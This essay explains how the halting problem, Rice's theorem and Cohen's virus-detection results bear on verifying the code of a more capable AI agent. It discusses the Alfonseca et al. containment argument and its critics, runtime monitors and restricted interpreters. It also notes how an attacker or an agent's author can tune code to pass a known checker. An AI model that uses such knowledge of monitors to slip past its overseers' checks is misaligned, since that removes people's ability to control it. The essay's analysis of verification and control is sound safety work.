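# Undecidability and Vingean limits on verifying a smarter agent's code

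## What a reader of an agent's code wants to know

In AI research, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Suppose an agent offers to manage a pension fund, or to keep its side of a bargain with another agent, and hands over its complete code as evidence that it will behave well. The reader of that code, who may be a person, a firm of auditors or another program, must decide whether to rely on the agent. The decision is hard when the reader is worse than the agent at planning and mathematics, and would not have thought of everything the agent will think of.

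Several ideas from logic, computer science and AI theory seem to bear on that decision. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can answer certain kinds of questions for every program. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where someone can't predict a more capable agent's exact actions but still has reason to expect certain results. Proof-carrying code offers the reader more hope, because it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated requirement. People who cite these ideas often have different questions in mind, and we need some terms to tell those questions apart.

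### A program of six lines

One small program is enough to explain most of the terms. The sign := gives the name on its left the value on its right.

```
read a positive whole number m
x := m
repeat:
    if x is even, x := x / 2; otherwise x := 3x + 1
    if x = 1, print "done" and stop
    if x = m, print "bad" and stop
```

The fourth line is the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. If it starts on 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, reaches 1 in its eighth round and prints "done". "Bad" stands for whatever the reader fears, such as an unauthorised transfer out of the pension fund. The program prints it only if the numbers return to the starting number without passing through 1. The program might also run for ever on some input, either because the numbers grow without limit or because they enter a loop that doesn't include the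 starting number.

The Collatz conjecture is the claim that every starting number leads to 1. If it is true, the program always prints "done". Nobody has found an exception or proved that none exists. In *The 3x+1 Problem*, Lagarias (2010) judged the problem out of reach of present-day mathematics. ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, still listed the full conjecture as open in late October 2026.

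The six lines are a *program*, a finite text of instructions, and the number m is its *input*. To prove things about all programs, mathematicians need a definition that does not depend on any one programming language. Alan Turing gave one in 1936. A *Turing machine* has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The tape starts with the input written on it. For each state and each symbol under the head, a finite table of rules determines which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Such a machine would be impractically slow, but nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that it could not carry out. A proof that no Turing machine can compute something therefore applies to every computer anyone could build, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes.

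A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine. It takes the text of a program and that program's data as input, and produces what the program would have produced. A laptop does much the same when it runs a downloaded application. Because a program can be an input, it makes sense for someone who reads code to look for a program that examines other programs.

### What it means to check a program

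Such an examination needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. For the six lines, it might be that the program never prints "bad" on any input. This is a *safety property*, a statement that a program never does a specified bad thing on any input. It is also a *semantic property*, one that depends only on what the program computes and not on how its text is written. Renaming x or translating the six lines into another language would not affect it. By contrast, "the text contains the word 'bad'" is a property of the text. "The program stops within a hundred rounds" is not semantic either, since a faster program can compute the same results.

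A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Whether a program's text contains a certain word is decidable, because searching the text settles it. A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is "no". "Does this program print 'bad' on some input?" is at least semi-decidable. An algorithm can run the program for one step on input 1, then for two steps each on inputs 1 and 2, then for three steps each on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. This search will eventually find an input that leads to "bad" if there is one, but otherwise it runs for ever without establishing that the answer is "no".

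A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". It is *sound* if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe program, and *complete* if it returns "safe" for every safe program. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that always returns "safe" is complete. A slightly more useful verifier would look for an instruction that prints "bad", and return "safe" if the program has none and "don't know" otherwise. This verifier is sound in a language as simple as the one above, where a program can print only words that appear in its text. It is incomplete because a safe program may contain such an instruction in a place it never reaches.

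A verifier needs proofs to do better. Suppose someone changes the fourth line so that an odd x becomes x + 1 instead of 3x + 1. The altered program could print "bad" only if there were a loop of numbers that avoids 1. Such a loop would have a smallest member x, greater than 1. If x were even, the next round would halve it. If x were odd, two rounds would turn it into (x + 1)/2, which is smaller than x. Either way, the loop would contain a number smaller than its smallest member, which is impossible. So no such loop exists, and the altered program is safe on all infinitely many inputs.

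That argument is in ordinary prose, so a reader has to follow it to check it. A *formal system* removes that need. It consists of an exact language for statements, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving one statement from others. A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements ending with the theorem, in which each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Checking the list requires no insight, so a computer can do it. One widely used checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

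A proof can be checked without being understood, as a recent case shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published what he believes to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, as about 175,000 files of Lean code. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that each step follows, but experts still have to confirm that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, while mathematicians disagree about the worth of such proofs when no person has read them in full. Similarly, when a program is proved to meet its specification, someone still has to read the specification carefully to confirm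 that it states what the program should do.

The checks a reader can try also depend on access. *Black-box access* lets a reader only run a program on chosen inputs, while *white-box access* also lets them read its code. A black-box tester of the six lines would see "done" on every run until they stopped testing. Mathematicians have learned more by using the code. Lagarias lists a result that any loop other than the one through 1 has at least 10,439,860,591 members, so the program could print "bad" only after more than ten billion rounds, which is longer than most testers would wait.

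In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

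### Four questions

Someone who wonders whether the code can show that an agent is safe may mean any of these:

- Is there one method that would check every program?
- Can anyone check this particular program?
- Can the reader afford the check?
- Can the reader predict what the program will do?

Rice's theorem is about methods that work for every program, but it is easy to apply it to a question about a single program. The online post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* responds to the common assumption that agent A could use agent B's source code to find out whether B has some property. It objects that, by Rice's theorem, no A can do this reliably for arbitrary B. It then doubts whether one agent could blackmail another, though the would-be blackmailer has only one program to deal with.

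The four answers differ for the Collatz program and its relatives. Lagarias recounts how John Conway constructed a rule of the same general type as Collatz's, with more cases, for which no algorithm can tell for every starting number whether the sequence ever reaches a power of 2. For each starting number, one can write a short program that applies Conway's rule and prints "bad" if it reaches a power of 2. No single method can check all of these programs correctly.

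Individual programs of this type may still be easy. The version with x + 1 took one paragraph, but nobody has an answer for the version with 3x + 1. The definition of "decidable" does not help to say what is missing, because the question of whether a single program is safe is trivially decidable. One algorithm can ignore its input and always answer "safe", another can always answer "unsafe", and one of them must be right about the six lines. To find out which, the reader needs a proof in some formal system that the reader accepts. Lagarias knows of no method even for finding out whether mathematics can settle the Collatz problem.

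When a program has finitely many possible inputs, the reader can in principle test them all, and the difficulty is computing time. Suppose the program accepts only numbers of up to 64 binary digits, as a good deal of ordinary software does. It is safe if every run stops without printing "bad". *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that every starting number below 2^71 leads to 1, which covers every 64-bit input. The computation used 12,395 years of ordinary processor time and 159 years of graphics-processor time on several European supercomputers. The 64-bit version is therefore safe, provided that Barina's programs and machines made no mistake.

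With inputs of up to 128 binary digits, the list is still finite but too long for anyone to check. The project's web page, Barina's *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, gives an average of five seconds for a block of 2^40 numbers on a modern graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor would need about 5 × 10^19 years. Better algorithms help a little. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n<2^N*, describes one that takes less than twice as long when the range doubles, but the range has to double 57 times to get from 2^71 to 2^128.

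A reader who knows that the 64-bit version is safe still knows little about the course of any one run. *Two Cellular Automata for the 3x+1 Map* works through the starting values 6, 7 and 8, which take 8, 16 and 3 rounds. Lagarias tabulates a hundred consecutive starting values near 3.14 × 10^37, counting each tripling and the halving after it as one step. Each takes 529, 659, 678 or 846 steps, and the order of these four counts looks nearly random. A simple model that treats whether each number is odd or even as a coin flip predicts about 600 steps. The reader can therefore estimate the length of a typical run quite well, but will in general have to run the program to learn the length of a particular one.

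People can also predict a program's output confidently without a proof. Most people who know the problem would bet heavily that the program will print "done" on a forty-digit number that nobody has tried. They would be relying on the coin model and a very long record of successes, neither of which rules out an exception among untried numbers.

### When the agent is a neural network

A reader can see the rule directly in the six lines. But most advanced AI agents today run on a neural network, whose code has two parts of very different sizes. One is a fairly short program. It takes a list of numbers that encodes, say, a piece of text, multiplies them by numbers from a stored table, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums, and repeats this with the next portion of the table. The other part is the table itself, whose entries are called *weights*. A large language model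 has billions of them. Instead of programmers choosing each weight, an automatic procedure called training adjusted them step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to what its developers wanted.

The Collatz program can take the same form. It divides x by a fixed number d, uses the remainder to look up a pair of numbers a and b, and replaces x with (ax + b)/d. With d = 2, the pair (1, 0) for even x and the pair (3, 1) for odd x, this is the old rule, except that tripling and the halving after it are now one step. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 leaves the program the same but reverses its expected behaviour. The probabilistic models that Lagarias describes predict that no start escapes to infinity with the old table and that almost every start does with the new one, although nobody has proved that even one start escapes with the new table. Conway showed that a rule of this kind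 can imitate a universal machine if it has a suitable longer table. A reader who had the program but not the table would therefore learn almost nothing about what it does.

For a neural network, disclosing the code means disclosing both the short program and the weights. Writers on auditing classify these differently. Casper and colleagues count access to the weights as white-box access, but put source code under "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) groups weights, source code and training procedure together as white-box access, typically without the training data. An agent's complete code also includes the conventional software around the network, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box auditors cannot study this software separately from the rest of the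 system. The code does not include the training data, which help explain how the weights came about but are not needed to run the agent.

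## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove

An agent's complete code, weights included, is a finite text, so another program can take it as input. A program *halts* on an input if its run ends, and the *halting problem* is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. No algorithm can do this, although it sounds simpler than checking safety. This result is the oldest obstacle to writing one program that could check every agent.

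### The halting proof

Suppose someone had written such an algorithm and named it `halts`. Given a program p and an input i, it would always return "yes" or "no" after a finite time, and the answer would always be right. Anyone could then use it inside a longer program:

```
contrary:
    read a program p
    if halts(p, p) = "yes", repeat for ever
    if halts(p, p) = "no", stop
```

Here halts(p, p) is the answer for p when its input is its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code, and `contrary` can likewise run on its own text. If halts(contrary, contrary) returns "yes", `contrary` enters its endless loop, so the answer was wrong. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops, so that answer was wrong too. Every other part of `contrary` is easy to write, so `halts` must be the impossible part.

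Given a specific candidate for `halts`, `contrary` is an ordinary program, and a person may easily see what it does. Suppose the candidate simulates p on its input and returns "yes" if the simulation ends. When `contrary` runs on itself, it starts a simulation of `contrary` running on itself, which starts another simulation, and so on without end. `contrary` therefore never halts, but the candidate never returns "no". For each candidate, the proof gives a program on which that candidate fails, but it does not give one program that defeats every method.

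Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the argument nor the phrase "halting problem" appears in his 1936 paper. They find the argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, each printing the binary digits of a number, and he wanted to know which of them would keep printing.

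### Turing's own argument

In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* otherwise. He gave each machine a number that encodes its table of rules. Then he supposed that some machine D could take any number and decide whether it belonged to a circle-free machine.

With D, he could describe another machine, H, which applies D to each whole number in turn, starting from 1. H skips the numbers that D rejects. When D accepts its r-th number, H simulates the corresponding machine until that machine has printed r digits, then prints a copy of the r-th digit. H's output is therefore the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. If someone wrote each machine's digits in a row, one row under another, H would print the digits on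 the diagonal, hence the name "diagonal argument".

H also has a number, K, and must eventually apply D to it. D always accepts or rejects, and a circle-free machine always reaches its r-th digit, so every stage of H's work ends and H prints digits for ever. H is therefore circle-free, and D cannot correctly reject K. Now suppose D accepts K as the r-th number on its list. H has printed r − 1 digits and must simulate itself to find the r-th. The simulated H reaches the same point and must simulate H again, so the r-th digit never appears. That would make H circular, so D cannot correctly accept K either. Therefore D does not exist.

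A shorter proof uses a machine that prints the opposite of each digit on the diagonal. Turing considered this proof perfectly sound, but he feared it would leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

Turing also proved that no machine can determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, a question closer to what a reader of code wants to know. Suppose such a machine, E, existed. Take a machine M. Let M1 be a machine that does the same as M but prints another symbol in place of the first 0, let M2 do this with the first two 0s, and so on. Build a machine G that applies E to M, M1, M2 and the rest in turn, and prints a 0 only when E finds one that never prints 0. G prints a 0 if and only if M prints finitely many 0s. Applying E to G would therefore show whether M prints infinitely many 0s, and the same method works for 1s. Together, the two answers would show whether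 M is circle-free, which no machine can determine in general, so E cannot exist. The argument works for any symbol, so if 0 stands for "bad", no general method can determine whether a program will ever print "bad".

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended this from halting and printing to almost everything about what a program computes. What a program computes, in his sense, is a matter of final results: for each input, the output if the program halts, and nothing if it doesn't. The theorem concerns any property S that meets two conditions:

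- If two programs compute the same thing, then both have S or both lack it.
- At least one program has S and at least one lacks it.

For any such S, no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the program has S. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states this as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" corresponds to "decidable".

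The proof turns every question about halting into a question about S. Suppose an algorithm `has_S` did decide S. Let `silent` be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose for now that it lacks S. Some program has S, so choose one and call it `model`. Given any program a and any input i, write this text:

```
t:
    read n
    run a on input i and discard the result
    run model on input n and return its result
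```

If a halts on i, t goes on to compute exactly what `model` computes, so t has S. If a does not halt on i, t never gets past that line, whatever n is, so it computes the same as `silent` and lacks S. Therefore has_S(t) returns "yes" exactly when a halts on i. We can write t quickly and never have to run it, and `has_S` always finishes, so writing t and calling `has_S` on it would solve the halting problem. If `silent` has S instead, we choose a `model` that lacks it, and has_S(t) returns "no" exactly when a halts on i.

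### What the conditions leave out

A property is trivial if every program has it, such as computing something that a Turing machine can compute, or if no program has it, such as solving the halting problem. An algorithm can decide a trivial property by always giving the same answer. Hardly anyone would want to check for such a property, so requiring S to be non-trivial excludes very little.

The requirement that S be semantic also excludes many properties that remain decidable, such as the length of a program's text or the absence of a particular instruction. Whether a program halts on input 5 within a thousand steps is also decidable, since a reader can run it for a thousand steps. Such properties can still be evidence about behaviour. For example, if a language has only one instruction for sending messages, and no way to create or call further code during a run, a program without that instruction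 never sends a message.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) develops a separate formalism for traits of machines, such as being moral or contained. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. This is a fair warning against applying the theorem to every property. The same output may be harmless on a screen and deadly when it controls a pump, so "harms people" is not necessarily a property of what a program computes. But a property outside the theorem's scope can still be undecidable, and one can often prove this by reducing the halting problem to it directly.

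The theorem is also about methods that must work for every program. Turing showed that no machine can compute the whole infinite sequence whose n-th digit records whether n belongs to a circle-free machine. As far as he knew, though, people might work out any given number of its digits, provided that from time to time they found "an essentially new method". He added in a footnote that one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free. A reader of one agent's code likewise needs a method only for that agent, and the theorem doesn't settle whether such a method exists or whether anyone will find it.

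### Harmful acts during a run

Rice's theorem covers the results a program returns, but people who worry about an agent mostly worry about what it does while running. Two programs can return the same annual report even if one of them emptied the pension fund in June. The theorem fits an agent designed to run indefinitely even less well. Such an agent never returns a final result, so in Rice's sense it computes the same thing as `silent`, whether it looks after the fund or steals from it.

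The reduction from the halting problem works without final results. For any program a and any input i, write:

```
u:
    simulate a on input i, without carrying out any of its actions
    empty the fund
```

This program empties the fund if and only if a halts on i. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program ever empties the fund would therefore solve the halting problem. The program must simulate a rather than let it act, because a might otherwise empty the fund itself and then run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the same construction, but their program's final step is to harm humans.

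### Confirming harm and confirming safety

If u empties the fund, anyone who runs it will eventually find out. If the harmful act depends on the input, a staggered search over all inputs and running times will eventually find an input that triggers it, if one exists. So "this program does the harmful act on some input" is semi-decidable.

"This program never does the harmful act" is not even semi-decidable, which means that no algorithm can confirm all harmless programs, and only those, in finite time. If one could, it could be run alongside a second algorithm that runs the program and watches for the harmful act. One of the two would eventually stop with an answer, so together they would decide the question for every program, which no algorithm can do. The limit therefore applies to reading and reasoning about a program as well as to watching it run. A computer can list all the proofs of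 a formal system and look for a proof that a given program is harmless, but if the system proves only true statements, this search must fail for some harmless programs.

Some endless runs are easy to recognise. If a Turing machine returns to exactly the same state, tape and head position, it will repeat for ever, and an observer who has kept a record of its earlier steps can notice this. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the difficulty lies in runs that neither end nor repeat. Their example is a program that prints another digit each time it finds a new pair of primes two apart, like 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and go on searching through larger numbers, and an observer will see only that no new digit has appeared for a long time.

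Promises to keep doing something are even harder to verify. "The fund will go on making payments forever" resembles Turing's question of whether a machine is circle-free. Observation can never confirm the promise, nor can it refute it, because the next payment might only be late. Hamkins and Nenu show that the circle-free question is strictly harder than halting, so even someone who could always tell whether a program halts could not decide it for every machine. A deadline makes the promise easier to check. "The fund pays by the first of every month" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite moment.

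### What a verifier can give up

These results rule out a verifier that works on every program, always finishes, and is both sound and complete, so every practical verifier lacks at least one of these four properties.

A search for a formal proof gives up the guarantee of finishing. A tester who returns "safe" after a million runs without an accident gives up soundness. Many tools that programmers use every day give up completeness and return "don't know" for some safe programs. Type systems are the most familiar example. A *type system* sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as numbers and pieces of text, and has rules about what a program may do with each kind. A type checker reads the code and refuses any program that breaks the rules. It would typically refuse a program with this line:

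```
if m × m < 0, x := 5 + "five"
```

The line adds a number to a piece of text, which the rules forbid. No whole number has a negative square, so the addition would never happen, but the checker does not check for that. Its refusal amounts to "don't know", and the programmer rewrites the line. The same technique could protect the pension fund. The instruction that transfers money might accept only values of the type "approved order", in a language where only the approval procedure can create such values. Any program that passed the checker would then transfer money only on approved orders, provided the checker and the approval procedure were correct.

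*Abstract interpretation* is another technique that gives up completeness. It works through a program using rough descriptions of the values instead of the values themselves. Take this program:

```
read a positive whole number m
x := 2 × m
repeat:
    x := x + 2
    if x = 7, print "bad" and stop
```

Suppose the description records only whether x is even or odd. x starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so it can never equal 7. The analysis returns "safe" after a few steps, although the program runs forever on every input. If the 7 is changed to a 2, the program is still safe, because x is at least 4 when the program first makes the comparison. But 2 is even, so the even-or-odd analysis returns "don't know". An analysis that instead recorded the smallest possible value of x would prove the version with 2 safe, but would return "don't know" for the version with 7.

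A better analysis could record both facts, and people keep building better ones, but any sound analysis that always finishes will still miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only a finite number, someone could add those programs to it as a list of exceptions. The result would be a sound and complete verifier that always finishes, which cannot exist.

The remaining option is to give up generality and accept only some programs. The choice of restriction needs care. One might demand a language in which the number of rounds of every loop is fixed before the loop begins. Every program in it halts, so the halting problem becomes trivial, but this program is still possible:

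```
read n
simulate a on input i for n steps
if a has halted by then, print "bad"
```

Given a program a and an input i, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and prints "bad" if a has halted by then. This program halts on every input, and it prints "bad" on some input if and only if a halts on i. Safety, here meaning that a program never prints "bad", is therefore undecidable even in a language where every program halts. Stronger restrictions can make it decidable. For example, if a program has only finitely many possible states, a checker can in principle go through all of them.

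### Cohen on computer viruses

Fred Cohen proved early in the history of computer security that detecting viruses is undecidable. He defined a virus as a program that can "infect" other programs by inserting copies of itself, sometimes altered, into their code. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a procedure D could correctly tell viruses from all other programs. He described a program that applies D to itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus. Any answer D returns about this program is wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

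He used a similar trick to show that no program can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. Each version runs D, now a supposed test of equivalence, on the pair. If D reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If D reports that they differ, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. D is wrong in both cases, so a reader who has approved one version of an agent has no general method for checking that the next version behaves the same.

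Early experiments showed that viruses were a real threat. Cohen (1987) reports in *Computer Viruses* that the first experimental virus took eight hours of expert work in November 1983. In each of five trials on a Unix system, the attacker gained all system rights in under an hour, and in under 30 minutes on average. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments on the system.

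Cohen still saw some use in detection. He noted that a defender can build a scheme to catch any particular virus, but an attacker can then write a virus that evades it. His sample virus put 1234567 in the first line of every program it infected, so a short program could refuse to run any file that began that way. The attacker could then change the line to 123456. Since precise detection was impossible, he suggested that users might accept many false alarms, and some missed viruses, to catch a large number. Limiting what programs could do offered firmer protection. A system whose only function is to display files cannot spread an infection, because nothing in it can modify a file. But he thought such limits unsuitable for software developers, and he considered isolation the only provably safe policy at the time.

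Evans (2017) reaches much the same view in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* and writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The program in Cohen's proof is also unusual because it has to contain the detector it defeats. A scanner could flag every program that contains a recognisable copy of the scanner, with a few false alarms. It could not recognise every disguised copy, because program equivalence is undecidable too. In practice, an attacker can more simply get hold of the scanner and keep altering the virus until it passes. Someone who writes an agent and knows how the reader will inspect it has the same advantage.

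### Deciding almost every program

Undecidability does not show how common the hard programs are, and for one kind of Turing machine they are extremely rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. The head starts at the left end of a tape full of 0s and can write only 0s and 1s. If it tries to move left from the first square, it falls off and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting. A machine with n states needs an instruction for each of the 2n combinations of state and symbol, and each instruction is one of 4(n + 1), so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible programs. The paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a program halts for a proportion of these programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

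The algorithm runs an n-state program for at most n steps and checks whether the machine halts or its head falls off the tape before any state repeats. If either happens, the algorithm can say whether the program halts. Otherwise it gives no answer. This method works for nearly all programs with a large number of states. In its early steps, a randomly chosen program of this size will almost always enter states it hasn't been in before. The instruction for each new state is equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head follows a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk goes over the edge with probability one. With enough states, the head will therefore almost certainly fall off the tape before any state repeats.

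The argument fails on a tape that is endless in both directions, because such a tape has no edge. Hamkins and Miasnikov have a much weaker result for that case. About 13.5% of programs (1/e²) contain no instruction that leads to the halting state, so they obviously never halt. They leave open whether the stronger result holds for two-way tapes. They admit that the dependence on the type of machine is unsatisfactory, and warn that what is true of "almost all" programs can depend on trivial details. In C++, for example, far more texts contain syntax errors than are correct programs. If the faulty texts counted as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial to analyse.

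The result is also of little use for checking a program written for a purpose. A machine that never enters the same state twice can run for at most n steps, so the algorithm does not determine whether a program halts if that program repeats a loop even once. The six-line Collatz program returns to its fourth line in every round, and an agent that manages a pension fund has to repeat its instructions every working day.

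## Does undecidability make a superintelligent program unverifiable?

A program that simulates another program and then empties the fund is something people would write only to prove a theorem. Applying the result to AI requires an argument that advanced agents are just as hard to check. Alfonseca and colleagues made a widely reported attempt in their 2016 preprint and published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

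### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R. Its input D is the state of the world, and it acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, a control strategy must stop R from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. They divide this task between two procedures:

```
Harm(R, D):
    return "yes" if running R on D would harm humans, otherwise "no"

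Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = "yes", do not run R on D
    otherwise run R on D
```

Their Theorem 1 is that no algorithm can compute `Harm` for every R and D. The proof is sound and uses the reduction from the last section. The program `HaltHarm` takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls `HarmHumans`, so it harms people if and only if T halts on I.

They add Assumption 2 to get from "every program" to a superintelligence. They say that because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and D must include every input such a machine could receive. They also assume that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They state as a corollary that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance.

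Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious in places in the 2021 version. They now acknowledge that people can predict whether some programs halt, and that approximate solutions to the containment problem may exist, though they expect at best a small but positive error rate. They still reject restricting what kind of program the agent may be. They think formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not, they think, work under such restrictions.

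Their definition of containment requires `Control` to let every harmless run go ahead. This rules out both a sealed box that prevents all harm by preventing all action and a cautious controller that refuses some harmless runs. (They do discuss complete isolation, but object that it would forgo the benefits of superintelligence.) Theorem 1 therefore leaves room for a sound verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" but is never wrong when it calls a program safe.

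They also claim that `Harm` must simulate R in isolation, since the check itself must not hurt anyone. But a checker can often avoid simulation. The even-or-odd analysis in the last section did not run the program, which never halts, yet it showed that x would never equal 7.

### One program or every program

Many popular summaries presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

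CSER also disputes Assumption 2. Engineers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and CSER sees no reason why such an AI couldn't surpass people at every task they routinely face. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose which programs to carry out and have reasons for their choices. CSER still regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk, and it does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice.

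Yampolskiy had noticed the same limit, even though he expects containment to fail. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he reports a general view among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain, but writes that the containment proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

This reply needs some refinement, because `HaltHarm` is itself a particular two-line program, and the proof varies only its input, the pair (T, I). So no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether this one program will do harm. The same is true of any universal program that carries out the harmful instructions in whatever program it simulates. Someone who has settled on a single program can therefore still face an undecidable question if they plan to run it on many inputs.

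But that question matters only to someone who wants to run `HaltHarm` on harmless inputs alone. Some Turing machines halt immediately, so `HaltHarm` does harm on some inputs. A reader checking for the safety property "never does harm on any input" can therefore tell at once that `HaltHarm` lacks it, and should reject the program.

### An interpreter with no way out

A universal program can also be safe, and easy to prove safe. An *interpreter* is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one by one. Suppose the pension fund uses a language in which only the instruction `transfer` moves money, and in which a running program cannot add to its own code or call other code. Someone writes this interpreter in that language:

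```
read a program p and an input i
repeat:
    look up the next instruction of p
    if it is a transfer, skip it
    if it is a stop, stop
    otherwise carry it out on a simulated memory that starts with i
```

The interpreter can run any program. If p contains no transfers, the interpreter computes what p computes, so no algorithm can determine for every p and i whether the interpreter halts. Yet the interpreter never moves any money, however long it runs and whatever p was meant to do, because the computer treats p as data and executes only the interpreter's own instructions, none of which is a transfer.

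Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, relies on the same ability of interpreters to execute or skip an outside operation at each instruction of the program they are running. In his experiments, he also counts any program without the forbidden instruction as safe.

This interpreter satisfies Assumption 2 because it can simulate a universal Turing machine, it accepts every input such a machine could receive, and its language contains a harmful operation. So the assumption alone is not enough to make an agent uncheckable. The argument also needs the premise that R really does whatever a simulated program tries to do to the outside world, and an agent's designers can make that premise false.

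A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The interpreter's halting behavior is undecidable and unpredictable, but a reader of its code can still be certain about the money.

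Of course, a program that can never pay anyone is useless as a fund manager. The designers could change the fourth line:

```
    if it is a transfer, carry it out only if the trustees have approved it
```

Much the same proof now shows that the fund never makes an unapproved payment, provided the approval check works. The check happens at the moment of payment, so nobody has to predict what p will do, whereas `Control` has to allow or forbid the whole run before it starts. Pérez-Acle lists such runtime monitors among the mechanisms that his impossibility results do not rule out, since they change how a program runs instead of classifying it in advance. But a monitor can only stop a harmful act that it can detect as an event. It can detect a transfer without approval, but no computer has a single instruction for harming humans that a monitor could watch for.

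### When the output can do harm

Suppose we change the original interpreter, which makes no transfers, so that it prints p's result when p stops. A clerk might pay any invoice it prints, or another computer might run the printed text as code. Printing some texts is then as dangerous as making a transfer, and for every text there is some p that makes the interpreter print it. The interpreter is therefore no longer safe on all inputs, and no algorithm can correctly decide, for every input, whether the interpreter is safe on it.

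Pérez-Acle proves a general result of this kind for rules that judge programs only by their visible actions, permitting some and forbidding others. If such a rule permits a program that runs forever without doing anything visible, no algorithm can confirm every permitted program without also confirming a forbidden one. The proof uses the same trick as `HaltHarm`, with a program that does nothing visible unless a simulated machine halts.

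The designers can again restrict the program instead. If the interpreter may print only "yes" or "no", a reader can confirm that it never prints an invoice by checking its print instructions. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's proposal to protect operators from manipulation through conversation by limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers.

That proof guarantees only which words the program can print. If doctors ask whether a drug is safe and act on the answer, a wrong "yes" can kill people, and checking the print instruction can't establish whether the answer is true. Alfonseca and colleagues have a stronger case here. People would want a superintelligent adviser for answers they couldn't work out themselves, and a short list of permitted outputs would seldom remove most of the danger without also removing most of the usefulness.

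### Whether today's agents are universal

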